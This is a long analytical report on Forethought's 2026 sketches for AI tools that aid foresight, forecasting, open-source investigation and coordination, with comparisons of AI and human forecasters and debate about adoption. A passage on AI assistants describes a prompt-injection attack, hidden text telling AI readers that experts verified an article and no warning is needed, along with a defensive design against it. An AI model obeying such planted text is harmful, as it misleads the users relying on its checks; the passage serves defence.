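The February tools are meant to help people see decisions coming, while the January tools help with decisions people already know they face. Forethought argues that humanity is heading into a world of advanced AI with little idea of the path it is on, which choices will matter most, or what options it will have when those choices arise. AI may also start to advance faster than people can follow without help.

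Forethought also worries about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over work and decisions. This can happen without any single step looking alarming. A tax office might let software answer letters, then judge appeals, then draft the rules, saving money each time. By the time officials realise that nobody on the staff could do the job without it, going back may be very expensive.

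The set describes three tools. Ambient superforecasting estimates what will probably happen, scenario planning explores what might happen and why, and automated OSINT is meant to establish what is happening now. Forethought expects the tools to benefit society as a whole as well as individual users. If many people have similar analyses, and know that others have them too, a government or company will find it harder to mislead them.

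### From a vague question to a forecast

Superforecasters are people whose track records place them among the most accurate forecasters of world events. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which they predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. Forethought wants anyone to be able to get forecasts of that quality by typing in a question.

A July 2026 trial in the blog Astral Codex Ten shows most of the steps. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and the blog's author wanted to know how likely it was to succeed.

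1. The author made the question precise himself, by asking how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. Forethought's tool would suggest several precise versions and perhaps let the user help choose.
2. An AI forecaster from the start-up FutureSearch split the research among several helper programs and cited 212 sources. It noted fifty years of failed vaccine efforts, the project's tight timetable and people's likely reluctance to keep using a nasal spray for a mild illness. Its answer was 7%.
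3. Forethought's tool would also explain how the precise question differs from what the user had in mind. A good vaccine that few people took would count as a failure here, while a fall in colds for some unrelated reason would count as a success. FutureSearch's AI also warned that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so a real fall might be hard to prove.

The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the wording. All three forecasts could be wrong, and nobody can check them until 2040.

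The explanation may be more useful to the user than the number. Suppose the project needs a working product, approval in time and wide use, and the tool gives each a 40% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The overall chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. A public health official who thinks wide use is 80% likely can see that the overall chance should be 12.8%.

Software can already write precise forecasting questions in bulk. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system that wrote 1,499 of them and looked up the answers several months later. By the paper's estimate, about 96% of the questions were clear and checkable, and about 95% of the answers were right. That would leave about 75 wrong answers, which would worsen the scores of confident forecasters most. Someone who gives a 90% probability to events that happen 90% of the time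 would see their Brier score worsen from 0.09 to about 0.12, while the score of someone who always said 50% would not change.

A precise question can still fail to capture what the user meant, so Forethought suggests a separate tool that looks for such failures.

### How AI forecasters compared with people

In its February sketch, Forethought said current AI forecasters were comparable to strong human forecasters. That month the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, an ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasting. Humans were still ahead, and Metaculus projected that AI could overtake its "Pro Forecasters" by mid-2027.

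The gap closed sooner than that. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench, which the institute runs, consists of questions about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI points out. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from databases of things like share prices or armed conflicts.

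The top system came from Cassi, a British start-up. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events, where past frequencies help less.

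"Parity" here means that no clear difference was found in the data. The institute gives a *p*-value of 0.41 for Cassi, which means if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A small or noisy sample can give a high *p*-value even when one side is better.

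The human forecasts in the comparison were also old. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024. The AI systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust for how hard each set was. It acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

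Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally do best in teams that keep updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a stake in the result, but the objection is fair. Good Judgment also questions whether the AI systems make their own forecasts or mostly copy the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and an earlier model's forecasts matched those prices almost perfectly.

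Dominus tested this by comparing 527 entries with the prices they had been given. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 entries were reliably less accurate than the price and none was reliably more accurate. On the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Copying the price would have scored about 70.9, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. Both seem to have improved on the price, though neither improvement is reliable after the same allowance.

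Simpler systems depend heavily on the market price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it, barely better than always forecasting 50%. Someone who asks about their own industry or town will usually have no market price to provide. The best systems search the web and would probably do much better than the baselines without a price, but the market results don't show how much better.

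Metaculus's contests provide a cleaner comparison. In its spring 2026 tournament, ten Pros and the ten best AI programs, or "bots", answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It then combined each group's forecasts into one team forecast. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pro team gave to the actual outcome. If the Pros give an event a 60% chance, the bots give it 57%, and it happens, the bots score about −5. If the bots had given it 49%, they would score about −20.

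Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for each season in which bots faced Pros:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The 2026 scores are close to zero, but Metaculus warns against calling the spring result a tie. The result's 95% confidence interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37. This would be good evidence of parity if everyone had agreed beforehand that a gap of less than 5 points was too small to matter, but not if they had agreed on 3 points. The interval rules out anything like the 20-point gap of a year earlier. As individuals, people still had an edge in the summer, when four of the ten Pros beat every bot.

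On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning that season at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten. The Cup got more attention than the FutureEval tournaments but is weaker evidence. Hundreds of people and bots enter, and the spring edition had only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. Partway through the summer, only four of the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such contests to exhibition matches.

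By December, Metaculus also had a public tool called Autocast. Users can ask it for a forecast on almost anything, which is the core of Forethought's sketch. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes trying it with Sylvain Chevalier, Metaculus's director of product. They asked about a war between the United States and China, and whether AI would kill 80% of humanity by 2100. A good record on four-month questions is weak evidence that those answers are accurate.

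### If the law passes, and because it passes

Forethought wants people to see which choices matter, so its forecasting tool would need to make conditional forecasts, which predict what follows from each option. An example is the chance of a serious AI accident if parliament passes a safety law. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around November 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement and were preparing a better test.

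Cassi replied that it was confident in its conditional forecasts and already sold them to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. These sales show demand, but the customers may have no better way than anyone else to check the forecasts.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a choice. In this invented example, the background risk from AI may be high or low, and parliament is more likely to act when it is high:

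| Background risk | Chance of this risk | Chance the law passes | Chance of an accident with the law | Chance of an accident without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Low | 70% | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The law makes an accident less likely whether the background risk is high (30% with the law, 40% without) or low (5% with the law, 10% without). But the law is more likely to pass when the background risk is high. In 100 possible futures, it passes in 38, and 24 of those have a high background risk. The expected number of accidents in the 38 is 24 × 0.3 + 14 × 0.05, or 7.9, so the correct conditional forecast with the law is 21%. Only 6 of the 62 futures without the law have a high background risk. The expected number of accidents in the 62 is 6 × 0.4 + 56 × 0.1, or 8, so the correct conditional forecast without the law is 13%. A minister who mistook the difference between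 these forecasts for the law's effect would reject a useful law.

To find the law's effect, the software has to compare cases with the same level of risk. It can then weight the accident rates for high and low risk by how likely each level is. With the law, the chance of an accident is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 12.5%. Without it, the chance is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19%.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI could do this for many background factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but feasible for software. At least one company already tries something similar. Choosing the factors is difficult. If the software omits one that affects both the law and the accidents, the bias remains. If it holds constant something the law changes, such as companies' spending on safety, it removes part of the law's effect from the estimate.

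Nobody can score these answers directly, because researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise in real politics. As a substitute, the Forecasting Research Institute is having AI systems forecast games of Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and continue from there many times, which gives them the true causal effect of the change. Good results would show that an AI understands the difference between conditional and causal questions, but not that it knows enough about parliaments to answer such questions about them.

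### Forecasts about AI and the distant future

Forethought most wants better foresight about AI, a subject on which forecasters have a poor record. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human forecasters and AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of hard mathematical questions, by the end of the year.

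Some experts see this as a single long-running error. AI's abilities tend to rise together, so one wrong assumption about the pace of progress can spoil many forecasts. Others suspect that superforecasters' usual method, which is to start from how often something has happened and adjust a little, fails for AI. People who extrapolated boldly from growing computing power did better. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress apparently doesn't help, because the forecaster just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

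The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that the institute launched in September. AIRO publishes forecasts of AI-related disasters by a group of leading models. Human estimates differ enormously. The institute's expert panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 25%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that AIRO's models put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

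Harford questions what such numbers achieve, but he sees one advantage in AIRO's approach. It also covers losses as small as a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which people may observe within a few years. If the models keep underestimating small disasters, readers will have reason to distrust their figures for large ones. A good record on small disasters would be less informative, because a catastrophe might come about in a different way.

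Few forecasters of any kind have a record over decades, and AI forecasters are too new to have one. Yann Riviere, a human forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. Researchers could test long-range AI forecasting by training a model only on old texts and asking it about events that have since happened. Forethought suggests this approach but notes that details of the set-up can cause problems. Such a model would also have far less to learn from than a modern one, so a poor result might be due to its limited training data.

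Decision-makers may not know what to do with an accurate probability. Telling the Future argues that they also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) takes a step in this direction by comparing forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, and printing the AI systems' reasoning. A politician could use it to find where forecasters disagree, which is often where more research would help most.

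### Running the future many times

Scenario planning is a way to explore such reasons. Companies and armies already use it, but it usually needs workshops and a lot of experts' time. Forethought's tool would let a user describe a situation and a possible action, such as requiring a licence to train the largest AI models, and would then simulate what follows.

1. The tool fills in the details. It might ask whether the licence covers existing models, and the user can choose an answer or have the tool try both.
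2. It identifies the main actors and forces, such as AI companies, ministries, rival countries and the price of chips, and researches them where necessary.
3. It moves forward in steps. At each step, AI systems playing the actors decide what to do, like people in a role-playing game. Another AI system, the game master, judges what happens as a result.
4. It runs the whole story hundreds of times, looks for patterns and lets the user ask questions about them.

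Suppose a large company moves abroad in 60 of 200 runs, and in 50 of those 60 a foreign government had first offered it a subsidy. The user learns that a subsidy offer usually precedes the move, and might plan for one before drafting the law. Forethought also wants the tool to flag unlikely events with large effects and points where a small change could lead to a different outcome.

The share of runs with a given outcome describes the simulator, not the outcome's real probability. With 200 runs, the margin of error on 30% is about 6 points, and with 20,000 it would be under 1 point, but more runs don't correct a biased game master. Suppose a crisis has five stages and a real 10% chance of turning violent at each. The chance of violence at some stage is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the game master is slightly biased towards drama and uses 15%, the simulated figure will be about 56%.

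Forethought says it sees a less clear route to improvement for scenarios than for forecasting. A forecaster can be scored on hundreds of questions, but stories about the future can only be compared with the one that happens, and most of the 200 will differ from it at the first or second step. The tool could replay historical crises, but a model that has read how they ended may reproduce the ending without understanding the causes. Experts can judge whether a story is plausible, but a plausible story can still be wrong.

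Forethought suggests starting with a simulator for wargames that have fixed rules. The rules determine what each move does, so the game master needs little judgement and researchers can study how well the AI actors imitate human players. The same is true of the strategy game Freeciv. But if a tool did well in such games, its developers would still have to show that its game master can judge how a real parliament or market would react.

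Some businesses already buy scenarios. Mantic describes likely regulatory developments for a large American company in its industry, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Forethought argues that even unproven scenarios can be useful because they make people consider possibilities they would have missed. That seems right, so early versions should probably show the paths and turning points but leave out the percentages.

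One reader of the sketches proposed combining scenario planning with ambient superforecasting, so that forecasts would automatically supply the probabilities for each scenario. Forethought also sees potential in combining the two. In the crisis example, a well-tested forecaster might correct the game master's 15% to 10%. A forecaster could also use scenarios to think through new situations, once experiments showed that this helped.

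One tool could then no longer be used to check the other, though. If a forecaster's 10% goes into the simulation, a result that agrees with the forecaster isn't independent evidence for the forecast. A builder could run some scenarios without the forecasts and compare the two sets of results on questions that resolve within a few months.

### What lies behind the news

Journalists and human rights investigators use open-source intelligence, drawing on company accounts, satellite images and official records. The work takes so long that most news coverage does without it, though intelligence agencies and large organisations have the resources to do plenty of it. Forethought wants readers to be able to click on any reported action or statement and see a short analysis of what may be behind it.

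If an AI company announced a three-month delay to its next model "for safety reasons", the tool's analysis program would compare the announcement with a database of facts and earlier inferences about the company, including its funding, staff and past delays. It would then suggest possible explanations, such as that the model failed a safety test, that the company is short of chips, or that the model is no better than a rival's. Another program would summarise the analysis in about a page, with the evidence for each explanation, and answer the reader's questions.

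The tool could also work out what each explanation predicts. A company short of chips will probably limit the use of its existing products too, while one that found a safety problem may hire more testers or tell the regulator. Forethought suggests linking automated OSINT to forecasting because predictions about visible events can be scored even when the motive stays hidden.

AI systems can now do much of the work of gathering information. Telling the Future describes how Preseen's forecaster read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. It estimates that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take a human forecaster a week. It also reports that AI forecasters can't open some web pages that people can, are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, and sometimes miss connections. Those weaknesses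 matter more for inferring a motive than for finding an election result.

One of Forethought's proposed first projects is an "auto-Bayesian controversy resolver", for cases where two parties give conflicting accounts. Its example is a company that blames a foreign state for a hack while competitors blame an insider. The tool gives the insider explanation 77% and the foreign state 23%. If someone started out thinking the two equally likely, this means that the evidence is about 3.3 times as probable if an insider did it (77 ÷ 23). Readers could enter their own starting beliefs:

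| Reader's initial belief that it was an insider | After the evidence |
|---|---|
| 20% | 46% |
| 50% | 77% |
| 80% | 93% |

Such a display would show readers how much of their disagreement is about the evidence and how much comes from different starting views. But the figures assume that one of the two accounts is true, so the tool would still divide 100% between them even if ordinary criminals did it and both accounts were wrong.

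The tool's evidence may also be selective, because the company decides which of its records to publish and will publish those that point abroad. A careful program would treat missing records as a clue, but an innocent company may also keep records private to protect customers. Forethought recognises that automated OSINT would give organisations more reason to reveal facts selectively, and that the most important cases are often those where the most is hidden. It thinks better use of public information would still make the tool worthwhile, but isn't confident about this.

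Validating the tool is harder than validating forecasts because the answer may never become public. A journalist may learn years later why a company delayed its product, or may hear only the official version. Forethought suggests starting with subjects where motives are fairly clear and the facts eventually emerge, such as how companies behave around their earnings reports. That would give the tool a track record, but mostly on easier cases than those where people would want to rely on it.

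### Who can afford foresight

Forethought worries that people could use these tools to devise schemes that benefit themselves at others' expense. If results keep improving with more computing power, those who can pay for the best foresight could use it to outmanoeuvre or manipulate everyone else and become even richer. Forethought thinks the tools are most likely to do good if they are widely available.

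Forecasts have so far become cheaper, which favours broad access. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The bot that won the summer Metaculus Cup was built by one man, cost a couple of thousand dollars in computing and data, and beat four start-ups that had raised a combined total of over $15 million.

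Combining forecasts from more bots also helps only up to a point. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, though the differences among these small teams may be noise. Teams of more than about 30 bots did clearly worse because the added bots were weaker. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

However, a rich user can spend money in other ways. Mantic gives its AI access to paywalled data, and a large organisation can add its own confidential records. Rich users can also ask many more questions. At FutureSearch's price of $8 per question, forecasting all 1,024 combinations of ten background factors would cost about $8,200. A government or hedge fund could afford that for every major decision, but a small charity could hardly afford it once.

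One of Preseen's founders used an early advantage in AI forecasting to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and others now had similar systems. Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers. He expects AI forecasters to dominate prediction markets soon, leaving little for ordinary investors, and he fears that Russia or China may have better systems.

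If that happens, markets may become less useful as an independent guide. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI forecaster matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, partly because it relied on market prices. When most traders are also AI systems, such a forecaster will rely largely on other AI systems' guesses.

How much unequal access matters depends on what people use the forecasts for. A trader profits from knowing something that others don't, so one trader's better forecasts come at other traders' expense. But a warning that a new AI system may cause a serious accident stays useful when more people hear it, and may be more useful if the company, its regulator and its customers all do. Forethought's case for broad access is strongest for shared dangers like this. Free public forecasts such as AIRO's can warn people about them even if computing power remains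 unequal. However, if everyone relies on the same few models, they will also share those models' mistakes about AI.

Public forecasts won't cover most of the questions whose answers give one party power over another. A company that commissions a thousand forecasts of how its regulator will respond to a new product has an advantage over a regulator that can afford ten. So cheaper access for regulators, courts and journalists would probably do more to address Forethought's worry than cheaper access for the public alone.

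## February 2026: whether people would use the tools

Forecasts help a regulator only if somebody there asks for them, and most of the other tools also depend on people choosing to use them. In the December set, Forethought acknowledges that its tools would do the most good if they benefited a great many people, but that most people won't care enough to look for them. When Forethought presented the series to its readers in February 2026, one argued that browser extensions, the obvious way to deliver several of the tools, almost never work.

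### Who read the series

Forethought posted its work on its own website and on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where many users worry about risks from AI. For example, it posted *design sketches for angels on the shoulder* on LessWrong and sent *AI tools for strategic awareness* to newsletter subscribers. Podcast apps carry an AI-narrated recording of the December set that is just under 34 minutes long.

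The response was small. *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) announced the December set on the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 February. One copy of the post shows 71 karma (the forum's score for votes) and nine comments by five people, one of whom wrote five of them. The April post on coordination drew 16 comments, including a summary the forum's staff generated automatically. On the Second Renaissance forum, *Forethought on AI for wisdom* got one reply, the complaint about "AI nag-ware".

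Neither academics nor the press seem to have assessed the series. In its overview, Forethought thanks 21 people for their input, about four times as many as commented on the February post about collective epistemics. Votes from readers who already care about the subject are weak evidence that other people would use the tools.

Forethought didn't test demand with prototypes either. In a comment under the April post, an author explained that a simple prototype mostly shows whether today's models are good enough, and that other people might be better placed to build one. Two of the authors had helped to run a fellowship in which some participants made prototypes. Forethought told a newsletter reader that several of the fellowship's 2025 projects were continuing, in several cases with support from the Future of Life Foundation. Even a crude prototype could show whether people still open it after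 the first week, which matters more for judging demand than how well the model performs.

### Five ways to find users

Forethought imagines a consumer product, an "epistemic guardian angel", that protects people from manipulative information and has a market like the one for antivirus software. But people with a computer virus often notice that something is wrong. People who have believed a misleading article feel well informed, so they have little reason to buy protection. They might sooner buy it for their children or parents.

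Another approach is to build the tools into social media, news sites or browsers. X's notes reach every reader of a post without anyone installing anything. But the platform has to agree, and Forethought expects advertising-funded platforms to resist some of its tools. It hopes they will change once they start losing users to healthier services, but those services would first have to attract users some other way.

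The tools could also benefit people who never use them directly. Forethought points out that almost nobody looks at data from weather satellites, yet many people get better forecasts because of them. Similarly, a journalist could run a citation checker before publishing, or a chatbot could consult a provenance database. This seems the most promising route for the December tools, since a few thousand expert users could benefit millions of readers. However, some experts might have a motive to use the tools selectively, which weather forecasters don't have. For example, a partisan commentator could use a rhetoric highlighter only on opponents.

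Forethought's fourth answer is to start with "hair-on-fire" users, whose need is so urgent that they will put up with a clumsy product. For rhetoric highlighting, these might be peer reviewers or legislative staff. For deep briefing, Forethought suggests people choosing a second-hand car, a home or a healthcare provider, because the stakes are fairly high and many people face similar choices. Eager users may also tolerate tedious data collection, such as the delayed ratings an aligned recommender needs. However, a successful car-buying tool wouldn't necessarily lead to one that a minister would trust when deciding how to regulate a new AI system, because it would have learned from standard decisions with many more precedents.

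Forethought expects the main users of the February tools to be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools may need a lot of time and computing power. The public would benefit indirectly, for instance through search results that include forecasts or news articles that draw on automated open-source intelligence. Within an organisation, a tool needs a champion willing to risk their own reputation and the organisation's resources on it.

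A ministry could gain overall from a forecasting tool while the one person able to introduce it loses. Suppose that person is the head of planning. If the tool correctly predicts that the minister's favourite project will be late, the minister is annoyed. If it wrongly predicts that the project will be on time, the head of planning gets the blame. A published record of past forecasts would offer some protection, because the head of planning could show that the purchase was reasonable even when a forecast failed. Forethought suggests building components and a track record before demand is strong, since some of the tools may have to be quite good before many organisations want them.

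Forecasting companies have since found buyers among hedge funds and large businesses, which supports the prediction that organisations would adopt the tools first. But these customers want to make money or plan for regulation, so their purchases don't show that someone inside a safety regulator would push to adopt them.

Forethought expects commercial demand to help the coordination tools more, since businesses have good reason to pay for faster negotiation and cheaper arbitration. It is less hopeful about diplomacy and decisions involving whole societies. It thinks confidential monitoring will probably need philanthropic or government money, because the costs come early and many people share the benefits.

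### The argument about browser extensions

In the most upvoted comment on the collective epistemics post, mako yass said that people had proposed annotations for the whole web before. mako yass thought such a tool could be built but wouldn't reach people, because browser extensions are almost never widely adopted. Users have to know they want an extension before they have tried it. Each person also installs it separately, so a feature that is useful only when everyone has it never gets started.

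Community notes are especially vulnerable to this because they need raters. Suppose 10,000 people read an article, and one in a hundred of those who see a note rates it. The median AI note in Li and Bakker's study of X received 22 ratings. For a note on this article to get as many, 2,200 readers, or 22%, would need the extension. If only 1% had it, the note would get one rating.

In a footnote, mako yass raised the obvious counterexample, ad blockers. By its unsourced figure, about 30% of internet users have one, with adoption about half as high on mobile devices. The footnote calls the 30% surprisingly high but adds that ad blockers appeal to nearly everyone and have been promoted for about thirty years. With 30% adoption, the note in the example would get 30 ratings, which is only just enough, even though ad blockers are among the most successful kinds of extension.

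Ad blockers also had an easier start because the first person to install one saw fewer ads that day, whether or not anyone else used it. Rhetoric highlighting could spread in a similar way because software does all the work, though the user would have to pay for it. The 30% figure therefore shows that extensions can spread when each user benefits immediately, but it is weaker evidence that tools that depend on other users would spread.

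The evidence from annotation tools is thinner. In the thread under Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' post, mako yass writes that people have built web-wide annotation many times and names Hypothes.is as the last version they tried. Nobody gives user numbers for it or says why people stopped using it, if they did. The example shows that people could build such a tool before the sketches appeared, but not whether poor distribution or a shortage of good notes held it back. AI might fix the shortage of notes.

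Another commenter, Henry Stanley, was already building community notes as a Chrome extension and found it easy enough to build. He agreed that distribution was a problem and suggested recruiting a core group to annotate a small set of pages, such as the top 20 posts on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. For example, if 1,000 people joined and each read five of the 20 posts, each post would have 250 readers with the extension. If a tenth of them rated a note, it would get 25 ratings. If the same people used the extension across the whole web, they would seldom read the same pages. Stanley also suggested hoping that a company such as X would buy the finished product.

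The plan seems sensible for a first trial, but a note that programmers on Hacker News find helpful may not help anyone else. X's formula relies on agreement between people who usually disagree, which a group with similar views can't supply, however many ratings it gives.

The longer-term solution, according to mako yass, is a different web, built on a new programming language, with software that people can extend much more easily. Users would move to it for better blogs, feeds and chat, and tools such as annotations could be developed there. When Stanley asked whether this was too ambitious, mako yass replied that Facebook, Gmail, Discord and X each had a chance to do something similar, and that WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, has done it by running small programs inside the app. However, a new web would lack the existing users that WeChat had. mako yass told Stanley that he should probably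 go ahead with the extension anyway.

### AI assistants and hostile pages

A third commenter, dschwarz, proposed putting the tools into AI assistants instead of browsers. Anyone can make a plugin for Claude, and the next step would be to get Anthropic to list it officially. Public registries of add-ons would help too, though dschwarz conceded that they leave most of the distribution problem unsolved.

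Offering the tools through an AI assistant suits deep briefing, reflection and forecasting, because people who want those already have a question to ask. It is less suitable for spotting misleading articles, because readers often don't suspect anything is wrong. In the Compass trial, people hardly ever adjusted their video feeds unless the software prompted them. An assistant would therefore have to check articles as people read them and flag problems without being asked. The company that makes the assistant would also decide whether to list a tool that criticises the company's products.

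In the thread on Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' post, mako yass objects that an AI in charge of the whole process is too easy to attack. Web pages can contain text written to manipulate AI systems. A dishonest writer might add invisible text to an article, telling AI readers that independent experts have verified every claim and that no warning is necessary.

Such attacks become more worthwhile as a tool gains users. If an attack costs $10,000 to develop and earns five cents for each deceived user, it loses money against a tool with 1,000 users and makes $40,000 against one with a million. A small pilot may therefore look secure mainly because nobody has bothered to attack it.

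As a remedy, mako yass favours making the AI subordinate to firmer software. For example, ordinary code could fetch the page and pass it to a model that has no access to the user's email or files and can only choose from a fixed list of labels. The hidden line might still produce a wrong label, but it couldn't make the assistant send anyone a message. This protection is harder to provide for a guardian angel or a negotiating agent, which needs private information to do its job.

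People can also abuse the tools. Unmoderated comments will annoy readers, mako yass predicts, and readers may decide not to read them. Voting systems like Reddit's need more users than a new annotation tool is likely to have. Instead, mako yass prefers a "web of trust", which gives prominence to notes from people in the reader's network. That would work with few users and make spam less of a problem. But it would lose much of what makes community notes useful, since a reader whose friends all share a false belief would see few corrections of it.

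Two smaller suggestions from mako yass fit Forethought's design better. AI-written notes could fill the empty pages at first and become less prominent as people contribute. The tool could also display how many of its users had viewed a page, so that readers know how much weight to give a lack of corrections. If each viewer has a 1% chance of correcting a false claim, and viewers act independently, the claim will remain uncorrected after ten viewers about 90% of the time, but after 500 viewers less than 1% of the time.

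### Who pays for the checking

A reader on LessWrong predicted that most users would be passive even if the tools reached them. The most active users would check claims only when they had time and thought they knew a subject unusually well. The reader asked what would motivate the people whose work everyone else relies on.

AI reduces the work, but people still have to be paid for what remains. Suppose software checks 1,000 claims at five cents each, and an expert audits 5% of the results at $50 each. The software costs $50 and the expert costs $2,500. With 100,000 readers, the total is about 2.6 cents per reader, which many would consider good value if they thought about it. But any reader can use the results without paying, and collecting 2.6 cents from each would probably cost more than it raised.

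One developer who responded to the February set on the Effective Altruism Forum is working on part of this problem with Scry, a searchable database of research papers, blogs and forum posts. Scry can store a model's judgement of a document so that others can reuse it. Rating a paper with a strong model might cost five cents, so rating 300 papers would cost $15, or 15 cents per person if a hundred people shared the results. The developer also imagines bounties for useful finds. Preparing the text for searching had cost about $500, but the developer wanted outside funding to work faster and reach more researchers.

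Each possible source of funding has a different problem. A platform can afford the work but may not want checks on its advertisers. Investors will pay for ratings of companies, but they profit from keeping those ratings private. Charities can fund free public checking, but a politician with a poor rating will point to the donors as a sign of bias. Volunteers avoid some of these conflicts, and X's Community Notes has long relied on them, but De and colleagues found that even Community Notes had too few participants.

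### What a tool offers its first user

The objections affect the tools unevenly, and much depends on what a person would get from a tool that nobody else had adopted.

| Tool | Value to a lone user | Main obstacle to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | AI notes with hardly any ratings | Too few raters, then moderation |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Nearly full value | The cost of checking each text |
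| Reliability tracking | Full value once the ratings exist | Paying for checks and audits |
| Provenance tracing | Little until the database is large | Paying for it before it is useful |
| Aligned recommender systems | Most of the value | Platforms that block add-ons |
| Deep briefing and reflection scaffolding | Full value | Remembering to ask, and competition from chatbots |
| The three strategic awareness tools | Full value | Finding a champion and earning trust |
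| Background networking | None | Other people have to join |

Epistemic virtue evals need very few users, because developers can train on the tests and journalists can report the results to the public. They do need independent testers, so the question of who pays still fully applies.

Background networking is the most vulnerable to low uptake, and Forethought suggests starting it in small communities. Community notes are nearly as vulnerable if offered as an extension, but hardly vulnerable if a large platform adopts them. The objection about extensions is therefore mainly a reason to approach platforms first.

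Who uses a reliability tracker matters more than how many people use it. If 200 political journalists checked it before interviews, ministers would have reason to be careful about what they promise, even if no voters installed it.

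## April 2026: tools for reaching agreement

People can agree about what is likely to happen and still fail to agree on what to do. Two AI companies might both expect that six more months of safety testing would prevent a serious accident. Both would rather wait together than not wait at all, but neither will wait alone and lose customers to the other. To wait together, they would have to negotiate terms, settle disputes about what the terms mean, and check each other's compliance.

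Forethought's last set of sketches, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, covers tools for reaching agreement. "Defense-favoured" refers to versions of the technology that should help protection more than abuse. Forethought argues that people miss many deals that would benefit everyone involved, and waste a great deal on conflicts, because talking, bargaining and settling disputes are slow and expensive. A deal that would gain each side £500 isn't worth making if negotiating it costs each side £600. States that fail to agree can end up at war. Forethought also expects competition to push all AI developers to go as fast as possible unless coordination improves.

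### From private interviews to a shared proposal

Fast facilitation, which Forethought considers the most achievable of its coordination tools, would help groups of 3 to 300 people make decisions. For example, 40 households might use it to decide whether to replace a shared boiler.

1. The AI reads the background documents and interviews each household privately for a few minutes, whenever it suits them.
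2. It builds a map of the issue that shows where people agree and where they don't. Nearly everyone might accept that the boiler has to go but disagree about how to divide the cost.
3. It looks up missing facts and works out who is most likely to change the picture, such as a resident who is a heating engineer.
4. It circulates a summary for correction and proposes a statement or a next step. People approve or complain, and it revises the proposal to win broader support. Important decisions get more rounds.

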